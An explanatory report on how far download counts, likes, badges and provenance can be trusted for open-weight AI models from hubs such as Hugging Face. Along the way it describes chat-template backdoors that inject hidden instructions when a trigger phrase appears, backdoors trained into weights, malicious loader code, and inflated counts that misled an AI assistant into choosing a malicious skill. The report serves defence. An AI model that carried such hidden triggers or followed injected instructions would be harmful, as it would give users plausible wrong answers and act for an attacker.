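# Trust signals and provenance for downloaded AI models and fine-tunes

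## What is in a downloaded model, and what can be wrong with it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download and run on their own machine. Most people get such models from a model hub, a public website where anyone can upload and download them. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosted over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues examined it in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Each model has a repository, which is a page and a set of files that the uploader can change at any time. In an address such as meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf, the part before the slash is the namespace, the name of the account or organisation that owns the repository.

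Nobody can look at several billion numbers and see what a model will do. People therefore rely on trust signals, which are things on a model's page that they take as evidence of safety, such as the download count, the likes, the uploader's name, a badge or a scan label. High download counts in particular serve as an informal sign that a file is safe, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Whether they are good evidence of safety depends on what could be wrong with the model, and that depends on what the repository contains.

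### The files in a repository

The weights take up nearly all the space. In large models they are split across several files, with an index that lists which file holds which part. Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives an example in which about 29 gigabytes of weights fill six files. The weights are useless without the model's structure, which a program builds using a small configuration file, usually config.json, that gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and the other necessary settings.

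Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The tokenizer files hold the list of tokens and the rules for splitting text into them.

A less familiar part of a downloaded model is the chat template, a script that turns a conversation's separate user and assistant messages into one long string. This is necessary because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, both built from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's puts a marker with the speaker's role before each turn. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers, so a cautious user cannot just delete the template. The template is also a program that runs every time someone sends the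 model a message. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions, loops and text handling.

Some repositories also contain Python code. Uploaders add it when their model has a structure that the standard software cannot build.

The last component is the model card, a README.md file that the uploader writes and the hub displays as the model's page. It opens with a block of metadata that lists the licence, the training datasets and the model from which this one derives. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the hub shows this stated parent on the page and lets users filter by it, but the uploader types in the entry. Hugging Face does not require a card or any particular section of one.

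### Base models and what people make from them

Strictly, a base model is the model produced by the first, huge round of training on text. On a hub, the term means whatever model someone started from. For example, Zephyr-7B is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B, but Hugging Face also uses it in its documentation as an example of a base model for others.

A fine-tune is an existing model that someone has trained further, and it comes with a full new set of weights. An adapter is a much smaller file of weight changes, most often of a type called LoRA, that a program loads on top of the base model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one. A quantized copy is the same model with its weights stored at lower precision so that it runs on a smaller machine.

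Quantized copies matter because a person who runs a famous company's model on a laptop is often running a file that a third party made. Fogel and colleagues point out that the big developers typically release full-precision weights and leave it to volunteers to make the compact files that people actually run. In April 2026 they counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, the usual format for such copies, across roughly 180,000 repositories. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original through the metadata.

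### What happens when a program loads a model

A user can download a model with one line of Python that gives the model's name to Hugging Face's Transformers library. By default, the library fetches the latest version, called "main", so the same line can fetch different files from one day to the next. Hugging Face stores files in git, a system that records every change, so the user can also request a specific branch, tag or commit. Revision pinning prevents the files from changing between downloads by specifying one exact version by its commit hash, a long code that identifies that state of the repository.

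The library then reads the configuration file and picks the matching model class, which is the code for that architecture. It builds a model with random weights and replaces them with the trained ones. If the repository has both safetensors and pickle weights, the library loads the safetensors version. The tokenizer and chat template are loaded separately and used once a conversation starts.

This sequence normally relies on model code from the Transformers library. If the repository includes its own Python code, the user has to allow it with the trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. Once the setting is on, the uploader's code runs with the same access to the computer as the user's own programs. Hugging Face recommends pinning the revision in that case, since the uploader might change the code later. That is good advice, but it doesn't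 protect a user who pins code that is already malicious.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's general-purpose way of saving an object to disk, and for years it was the normal format for PyTorch weights. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. One type of instruction imports a function by name. Another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies. Python needs this to rebuild complicated objects, and it means that opening a pickle file can amount to running a program. (A tool can list the instructions without executing them, which is how scanners work.)

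PyTorch, the machine-learning library that made pickle so common here, has since tightened its loader, *torch.load*. From version 2.6 on, the loader by default runs only the functions that plain weights need and blocks all other imports. Its manual page still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source." *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickles, cites a finding that the restriction stops 15% of files on Hugging Face from loading. The obvious way for a user to load one of those files is to switch the restriction off.

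The safetensors format has no place for instructions, so loading a file cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. The Safetensors documentation says that a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header then lists each block of numbers with its name, type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. Safetensors has since become the default on Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

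Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only formats such as safetensors shift the trust problem to the code for the architecture, which has to come from elsewhere. Code from an established library is fine, but if it comes from the repository through trust_remote_code, the user is running a stranger's program. Storing the weights in safetensors doesn't make that program safe.

GGUF instead packs everything into one file. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts a short header first, then a long list of named fields, then the weights. The fields include the model's settings, tokenizer and chat template, as well as free-text fields for its name, author, parent models and the person who quantized it. Anyone can rewrite these fields, so they don't prove where a model came from. Debian publishes the manual for a command-line tool that copies a GGUF file with a new name, description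 or chat template. The specification still has a to-do note about the metadata that would tie an adapter to exactly one base model.

### Four kinds of harm

Code that runs when a user loads the model is the harm closest to ordinary malware. It can be in a pickle file or in the repository's Python code. The target is the user's computer, including its files, passwords and access keys, and the model itself may still work normally afterwards.

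Hidden instructions in the chat template affect the model's answers rather than the computer. Fogel and colleagues built templates that look for an ordinary phrase in the user's latest message. If the phrase is there, the template adds a secret instruction before the conversation, in the position that models treat as most authoritative. If not, the template's output is identical to the original template's. They tested eighteen models from seven families, using 500 factual questions in each of four conditions (original or altered template, with or without the phrase). Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no phrase, hardly changed with only the phrase or only the altered template, and fell to 15% with both.

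The wrong answers were plausible. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model given the hidden instruction answered doctor, when the correct answer is priest. Models that follow instructions also follow this one, so there is no malfunction to notice. The effect carries over to agents, which are models that act through software tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the altered template led Mistral-8B to carry out the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%, but Qwen3-8B in only 19%. Without the trigger, the rate stayed below 1% for all three.

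Blocking the template's access to the operating system does not help, because the damage is in the text the template writes. However, templates are readable, so anyone can compare one line by line with the original developer's version. Organisations often customise templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference is only a reason to look closer.

Behaviour trained into the weights is harder to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Attackers can add one by poisoning the training data, fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly. Fogel and colleagues describe an earlier method, Virtual Prompt Injection, that uses fine-tuning to make a model act as if the attacker's text came before the user's message. The result looks the same from the outside as the template attack, but switching to a clean template doesn't remove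 it, and there is no line of text to inspect. Safetensors doesn't protect against it either, because the format guarantees only that the file holds nothing but numbers, and the trained behaviour is in those numbers.

The remaining harm is a false description of the model, which requires no technical trick. An uploader can label a file as a quantized copy of a well-known model when it is a copy of a different model, or of the same model after further training that the model card doesn't mention. The uploader can also invent test scores or name a licence that does not apply. Such a file might load safely and contain no backdoor, but the user would still be wrong about what it is. An attacker would naturally use a false description to deliver any of the other harms too, since they have to persuade someone to download the file.

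### Unaltered, genuine, documented, well-behaved

People often confuse four properties that a file can have independently. Integrity means that every byte of the file matches a reference copy. People usually check this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Authenticity means that the file comes from the party it is supposed to come from. Provenance is the record of how the model was made, including the base model, the data and the training steps. Good behaviour concerns what the model does when people use it.

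OpenSSF's *CWE-502*, a guide to secure coding in Python, warns that even data from a trusted source may have been tampered with on the way. Checking a file's hash is not enough on its own, because an attacker can publish a malicious file alongside a hash that matches it. Hugging Face says that a signature on an upload guarantees where the file came from, but not that it is safe.

A model can have integrity, authenticity and provenance and still behave badly. For example, a respected company might fine-tune a coding model on public code to which a stranger has added poisoned examples. The company signs the result and publishes an accurate record of the base model, the datasets and each training step. When a user downloads the file, the hash matches and the signature is valid, but the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Conversely, an anonymous, unsigned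 upload with an empty model card may be harmless.

### How to weigh a trust signal

The useful thing to ask about any signal is how often it appears on malicious models compared with harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the signal says nothing. Below 1 it is reassuring, because it turns up more often on harmless models; above 1 it is a warning. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on a user's estimate:

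posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with M for a malicious model, H for a harmless one and S for the signal:

P(M | S) / P(H | S) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(S | M) / P(S | H)]

The prior odds are the odds that a model is malicious before the user looks at the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose that one model in a thousand is malicious, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and that a badge appears on 30% of malicious models and 60% of harmless ones. The ratio of those two rates is 0.5, so the posterior odds for a model with the badge are 1 to 1,998. The model is then about half as likely to be malicious, which is useful to know but far from proof that it is harmless.

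The same calculation applies to warnings. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the security firm JFrog notes that code inside a weights file is not always malicious. If such code appeared in half of all malicious models and 1% of harmless ones (again, invented figures), the ratio would be 50. The odds that a model with such code is malicious would rise to 50 to 999, or about one chance in 21, so most of these models would still be harmless.

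Attackers can make a reassuring signal less reliable by faking it. If the badge in the example can be obtained by fraud for a few dollars, attackers will buy it, its frequency on malicious models will climb from 30% towards 60%, and the ratio will drift to 1. A signal should therefore be judged by how hard it is to fake as well as by its past record. It also has to be harder for attackers to get than for honest publishers. If it is hard for everyone to get, honest hobbyists will go without it too, and its absence will be only weak evidence that a model is malicious.

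The ratio also depends on which harm the user has in mind. If a repository contains only safetensors weights and no Python, that is strong evidence against code that runs on loading, but almost no evidence about a backdoor in the weights. A user can multiply the ratios of several signals only if each signal adds information that the others do not. Downloads, likes and rankings tend to rise together, so all three may provide little more evidence than any one of them.

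## What do download counts and likes measure?

A model's download count measures requests to Hugging Face's servers, not the number of people who downloaded it. Likes come from people, but those people may not have run the model. Hugging Face designed neither figure to measure safety. Any reassurance they offer is indirect and depends on the assumption that one of the many users would have noticed a problem.

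### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts only requests for certain "query files". A repository usually contains many files, so counting them all would turn one download into dozens. The default query file is config.json, the model's settings file, but the makers of a library can choose different ones for their own models. For the NeMo library, every file that ends in .nemo counts. Every GGUF file also counts, because each one is self-contained. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten quantized GGUF versions therefore adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face says most people fetch only one.

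The rules can also miss downloads. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, if a repository has no recognised query file, its counter can stay at zero while people download the weights.

The standard download count covers the last 30 days. The hub also keeps an all-time total, which programs can request separately. The forum thread *Model download statistics* quotes both definitions. An all-time total should never fall, but in June 2026 a user who recorded it regularly saw it fall for three popular models. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), the user reported that Qwen3.5-4B went from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee replied that the issue was known and the team was working on it. Small differences between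 two models' counts therefore mean very little.

### Caches, repeat fetches and automated tests

The download count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details about it, such as its size. After the first download, the Transformers library caches the files on the user's disk, and on later runs it can send a HEAD request to check the hub for a newer version. A person who restarts a program 50 times in a day can therefore add 50 downloads while transferring the model once.

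Hugging Face counts all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats* page. Its page on model downloads mentions no such rule.

Much of the download traffic is automated. Developers often set tests to run whenever they change their code, and a test that needs a model will download one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its test system downloads OPT-125M, a small older model that few people use. Hosted services can also raise the count. Some years ago, jodiak asked in *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?* why an unused private model already had about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee answered that the company's own hosted inference service increased the counter each time it loaded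 a model.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records, which let them limit the count to one download per user per day. They counted about 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. The public counter includes every request for a query file, so repeat requests may make up a large part of its figures.

Download counts also distort some kinds of use more than others. AI World points out that people who use the desktop program LM Studio need to download a model only once. A year of daily use at home may therefore add one download, while a server that downloads the model again every hour adds thousands.

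Even after removing repeat downloads, Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which they attributed to outdated software that keeps loading them. Their main analysis excluded downloads of models more than a year old. That makes sense for studying trends, but in the public counts, the models with the longest records also have the most automated traffic. A later version of their paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, treats downloads as a rough stand-in for attention and reuse, and warns that they do not directly measure how often anyone runs a model.

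### Likes and the trending rank

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can like a model without having loaded it. In a spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) describes likes as a sign of attention that does not always reflect use. Some people like a model just so they can find it again.

Likes and downloads are loosely related across the whole hub because obscure models have few of either, but the most downloaded models are rarely the most liked. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, compared the 25 most downloaded repositories of 2026 with the 25 most liked and found only one on both lists. Likes cluster around major launches. The most liked model in Hugging Face's spring report, for example, was DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 went viral. Most downloads are of small models that other software uses as components. The community article *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded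 entities on Hugging Face* reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 92% of downloads.

The trending rank is harder to interpret. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* lists a trending score separately from likes and downloads, but the code that users install does not contain the formula. Researchers generally treat the rank as a measure of short-term attention. According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A trending model is therefore likely to be a new one that few people have had time to examine.

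### A few models get nearly all the downloads

Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the hub at the time, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report gives the same percentage for only 200 models, but this appears to be a misreading. Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 models for each of 265 weeks, which came to 2,875 different models. Downloads look even more concentrated on the public counter. In figures for August 2026, theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

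A low download count is very weak evidence that a model is malicious. If malicious models are a small minority, roughly 85.6% of harmless models also have fewer than 200 downloads. Even if every malicious model had fewer than 200 downloads, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.856, or about 1.17, so a count that low would raise the odds that a model is malicious by about 17%.

A high count could be much more informative, because only 14.4% of models reach 200 downloads. If 1% of malicious models reached 200, the ratio of the two rates would be about 0.07, and a high count would be strong reassurance. If 14.4% of malicious models did, the ratio would be 1 and a high count would be no evidence of safety. How much a high count reassures therefore depends on how often malicious models become popular, through either real or fake downloads.

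### What developers go by

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang et al., 2023) reports interviews with twelve practitioners about how they choose and reuse models. They valued properties including provenance, reproducibility and portability (how easily a model moves to another setting). The obstacles they described were missing information, models that did not perform as claimed, and security and privacy risks. The missing information helps explain the appeal of popularity, since almost every model page has a download count while many model cards contain little about a model's origins.

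Twelve interviews from before the boom in open-weight chat models are thin evidence about developers today. More recent evidence comes from developers' code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged in its public database as of January 2026. The flags cover files that could run code when loaded, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, and backdoors built into a model's structure. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for each model's exact name. They also looked for fine-tunes with a flagged model listed as their parent, and for Spaces, which are web applications on Hugging Face.

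| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of fine-tunes | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tunes |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The applications had 10,837 likes in total. Someone who likes an application is unlikely to know which model it runs, let alone whether a scanner has flagged that model.

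Protect AI's scanner flags models automatically, and Nguyen and colleagues relied on its labels without running the models, so a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model that appeared most often, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A program may also name a model in its code without ever loading it.

The most widely used flagged model, apart from test models, was a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, whose name Nguyen and colleagues shorten to lxyuan/distilbert-student. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file might run code when loaded. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories, including Spark NLP, an established language-processing library, and other people had built 24 fine-tunes from it. Nguyen and colleagues do not establish whether the flag is correct. If it is, people downloaded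 a dangerous file hundreds of thousands of times without being put off. A false alarm would mean that the users' good experience was a better guide than the scanner.

The result also doesn't provide a likelihood ratio for popularity, because Nguyen and colleagues did not run the same searches for unflagged models to give a figure to compare with the 22.1%. It does show that flagged models are not always obscure.

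### Whether developers check what they load

If developers verified each model before loading it, a model's popularity would reflect thousands of separate checks. To see what developers do, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 of the repositories. They converted each file into a graph of its structure and data flow, marked each appearance of a flagged model's name, and used a search algorithm to find the graph patterns that recurred most often around those names.

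Removing duplicates left 195 code patterns for loading a model, which fell into four types. The code passes the model's name straight to a loading function, stores it in a variable first, sends it through a function the developer wrote, or uses it only under some condition. None of the patterns checked a hash or signature. The conditions in the fourth type were practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

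A search for frequent patterns can miss a precaution that only a few projects take. It also can't detect checks outside the code, such as a company's list of approved models. But if these developers normally checked a model's hash, the search would probably have found it.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted 533 places where the code loaded a flagged pickle-type file in a way they considered vulnerable. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. The current defaults of PyTorch and Transformers already give some protection when the safeguard is left out, which makes the omission less serious. The 48 places where developers had switched on trust_remote_code are harder to excuse, since that setting exists to make people think before they run an uploader's code.

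A model can have many users even if few of them have inspected it. Most may have trusted it because many other people were using it.

### When more users do help

There is still a good argument for popularity as a trust signal. Eric Raymond wrote of open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Each extra user might notice a problem, and reporting it can protect the others. Security researchers also have more reason to examine a model that many people use. And a model that has been widely used for two years without a serious complaint has a track record that a new upload lacks.

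Suppose that each user, independently of the others, has a probability p of noticing and reporting a fault. The chance that at least one of n users does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing and reporting a fault, the chance that at least one will do so is 1% with 100 users, 63% with 10,000 and over 99% with 50,000. Popularity can therefore be a powerful safeguard even when almost all users are careless. However, if ordinary users can't see any sign of the fault, each user's chance is zero and having more users won't help. The download count also shouldn't be used as the number of users, because it can include automated tests that fetch a model every night and will never report odd answers.

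*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the top 30 models by likes, downloads and trending rank for each of 24 types of task, a total of 1,280 different models. Only 60 of them had 50 or more discussion threads from users. The researchers read 662 threads from 38 of these models and sorted them by topic. People wrote most about access and licences (137 threads) and getting the model to run (121). None of the seven categories or 17 subcategories is about security.

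This gives little support to the idea that many users search popular models for hidden code, but it doesn't prove that users overlook attacks. Most of the 38 models came from well-known developers, and people who find malware may report it to Hugging Face privately.

The argument that wide use exposes problems is strongest for malicious code that runs when a user loads the model. Such code has to do something on the computer, perhaps read stored passwords or open a network connection, and security software or an alert administrator may catch it. Other people can then confirm the report by examining the file without running it. Wide use over a long period is therefore evidence that a model doesn't contain such code, at least when the attack would be clumsy.

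Chat templates are a weaker case because they are plain text, so one careful reader could expose a hidden instruction for everyone. But in the attack by Fogel and colleagues, the answers stayed normal until a certain phrase appeared, and were plausible even then. Users who look only at the answers have almost nothing to notice. Detection depends on how many people compare the template with the original developer's, and the download count doesn't measure that.

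Popularity helps against faults trained into a model's weights if they show up in ordinary use. Users complain quickly about a model that writes nonsense or ignores instructions, and Liu and colleagues found 53 threads about the quality of models' output. Popularity helps less against a backdoor with a secret trigger, because ordinary use may never set it off.

For false descriptions, the benefit depends on how big the lie is. Users will probably find out if a model is far worse than its card promises. Some people in the threads Liu and colleagues studied had tried and failed to reproduce published test scores. Users are much less likely to discover that a file is a copy of a closely related model, or that the uploader has named the wrong licence.

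All of these cases require that the earlier users had the same files. The hub counts downloads and likes for a repository as a whole, and the uploader can replace its files without losing either. Someone who loads the "main" version a day after an update is one of the first people to try the new files, even if the page shows a million downloads. A user who wants to benefit from other people's experience is better off pinning a revision that has been public for some months.

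## How easily can counts, likes and rankings be faked?

Counts, likes and rankings take little money or skill to fake, and attackers have almost certainly faked them on Hugging Face already. Popularity becomes a weaker trust signal as the share of malicious uploaders who do this grows, and even a small share is enough to make a high count worthless as a signal.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter rose to first place on Hugging Face's trending list. It posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, and its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. HiddenLayer, the security firm that found the malware, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the fake card differed by telling users to copy the whole repository to their computer and run either start.bat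 or loader.py.

The loader.py file opened with a decoy, a dummy model that printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other servers. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

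Because the command was on another website, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository. Pinning the revision would have kept loader.py the same, but the file could still have run something different each time.

HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May. The repository gathered about 244,000 downloads (nearly four per second) and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it for breaking the terms of service. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated".

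The evidence is strongest for the likes. HiddenLayer sorted the 667 accounts by username and found that 504 had a first name, a surname and three digits, while another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. A real audience would have more varied usernames, although plenty of real people use these two formats.

Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. Those repositories contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address, so they appear to be an earlier part of the same operation.

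Downloads don't come with usernames, so the evidence that they were fake is less direct. Anyone who arranged 657 fake likes had the same reason to inflate the downloads, and the public counter includes repeated automated requests. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many of the 244,000 downloads were real. Some probably were, since first place on the trending list puts a model in front of many people. It is also unclear how much the fake likes helped the model reach first place.

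### Why downloads are not victims

Even if all 244,000 downloads had been real, we couldn't tell from them how many people were infected, because a person had to run one of the files on a Windows computer to be infected. Someone who downloaded the repository to a Linux server, or who only looked through the files, was unharmed. HiddenLayer doesn't give a number of victims.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, though people writing about these attacks often treat the two figures as the same. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The "victims" in the title are these downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of GGUF files and later changed the chat template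 so that the model would print the command to unpack it. A download therefore did no damage unless someone ran that command, and people who downloaded the files before the change would not have seen it. Someone who downloaded several GGUF versions would also be counted several times.

### A "model" with 28,412 downloads and no weights

A campaign uncovered by the firm Pluto Security in autumn 2026 is harder to interpret. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that it began in September and grew to 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's open-weight language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards using the programs Xinference and GPUStack. If these users had enabled trust_remote_code, the repository's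 Python code ran before any model loaded.

The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. By 28 October the repository had 28,412 downloads.

Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

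Antipov gives no evidence that the attacker inflated the count of 28,412 downloads, but offers no other explanation for it. The count looks odd next to the others in the campaign, which had a little over 32,000 downloads in total. That leaves roughly 4,000 for the other 30 repositories, or about 130 each. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar figure for an earlier fake, a different repository with no real weights that collected 108 downloads in its three days online in March. At that rate, it would have taken more than two years to reach 28,412.

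The attacker may have bought or generated the extra downloads, but a few servers reloading automatically could also explain them. Fifty machines that each restarted 14 times a day would produce 28,000 downloads in 40 days, so the count should be treated as unexplained.

Antipov repeats Pluto Security's warning that downloads should not be counted as infected servers. Payments and mining activity are better evidence that the attack worked on at least some machines. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

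### Fake stars on GitHub

Nobody has published a hub-wide count of fake likes on Hugging Face. The closest study is of GitHub stars, which users give to repositories much as they like models. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns.

One pattern is an account that stars a single repository, does almost nothing else and then goes quiet. The other is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at around the same time. The researchers looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository received at least 25 stars from those accounts within 30 days. Sellers of stars will find it hard to avoid both patterns, because using throwaway accounts produces the first and reusing accounts to fill orders quickly produces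 the second.

The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some went to famous projects that had probably not bought any, because fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if more than 10% of its stars were fake and, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

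There is no list of known fake stars to test the method against, so the researchers checked it in two other ways. In a malware campaign already documented by others, the method caught 688 of 847 repositories, or 81%. They also found that about 90% of the repositories it flagged for fake-star campaigns had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that something was wrong with most of them, although it doesn't prove that any particular star was fake.

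The share connected to malware is less certain. Because the repositories had been deleted, He and colleagues could not inspect them and relied on their names, many of which advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Similar repositories that were still online contained malware, and the researchers infer that most of the deleted ones probably did too. That is plausible, but GitHub also deletes pirated software for copyright reasons. The researchers also examined a random sample of 299 repositories that were still online and, leaving aside those that had trended or had published packages, found that 93 (31%) were spam or phishing.

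Many of the other projects with fake stars were ordinary ones whose owners wanted attention. The largest category of these was AI, including code for academic papers and products from start-ups. Fake stars are therefore a warning sign, but many people who buy them are only trying to impress investors or employers.

In July 2024 the researchers listed seven sellers of stars, who charged $0.10 to $1.62 per star and had minimum orders of 20 to 100. Several promised delivery within hours. At the lowest price, 667 stars would cost $67. Likes on Hugging Face may cost more or less, but the work involved is similar, and someone who expects to make $5,000 from a mining campaign could afford even $1,000.

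Fake stars may attract a few real ones, but only briefly. He et al. compared each repository's real and fake stars from month to month. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but with fewer real stars from then on. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with a first-month gain about five times as large. These are correlations, and people who buy stars may also run worse projects.

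The long-run penalty might lead a start-up to conclude that buying stars is a waste of money, but it hardly matters to a malware distributor, because 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

### How researchers topped the ClawHub rankings

Two security experiments in early 2026 show more directly what happens when someone fakes a download count. Both involved ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the AI assistant OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot, then Moltbot). A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the assistant a task such as managing a calendar. A malicious skill can do a lot of harm because the assistant often has access to its owner's accounts and files.

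Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill with a deliberately harmless backdoor and raised its download count to over 4,000. O'Reilly told The Stack, a technology news site, that the registry did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The skill topped the chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

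Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a second, larger experiment. The security company's researchers used a skill that claimed to manage Outlook email and calendars but also sent them the username and network name of each computer that ran it. ClawHub's normal download route limited repeat requests and counted each user or IP address at most once an hour per skill. However, the developers had left a function that increased the counter open to the public, without any of these checks. The researchers used it to add more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category.

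Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. These runs are much better evidence of exposure than a download count, because each one sent a message to Silverfort's server. The number of people who ran it may be fewer than 3,900, since one user can run a skill many times. Silverfort didn't publish the same skill with an honest count for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the runs were due to the fake popularity.

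The researchers then asked an OpenClaw assistant to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs, explaining that the skill had the highest score. ClawHub based its scores partly on downloads, so the fake count misled the assistant just as it could mislead a person. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report on 16 March.

### What fake counts do to the odds

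An example with invented numbers shows how much damage a few fakes can do. Suppose that one repository in 10,000 is malicious. If all counts are honest, 2% of harmless repositories and 0.1% of malicious ones pass 10,000 downloads. The likelihood ratio for a high count is then:

0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05

A high count therefore cuts the chance that a repository is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000, which would make it an excellent trust signal.

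Now suppose that a share b of malicious uploaders buy enough downloads to pass 10,000, while the rest behave as before. The ratio becomes:

[b + (1 − b) × 0.001] / 0.02

| Malicious uploaders who buy counts | Malicious repositories with a high count | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a repository with a high count is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.55 | 1 in 18,200 |
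| 1.9% | 2.0% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 2.5 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 20% | 20.1% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

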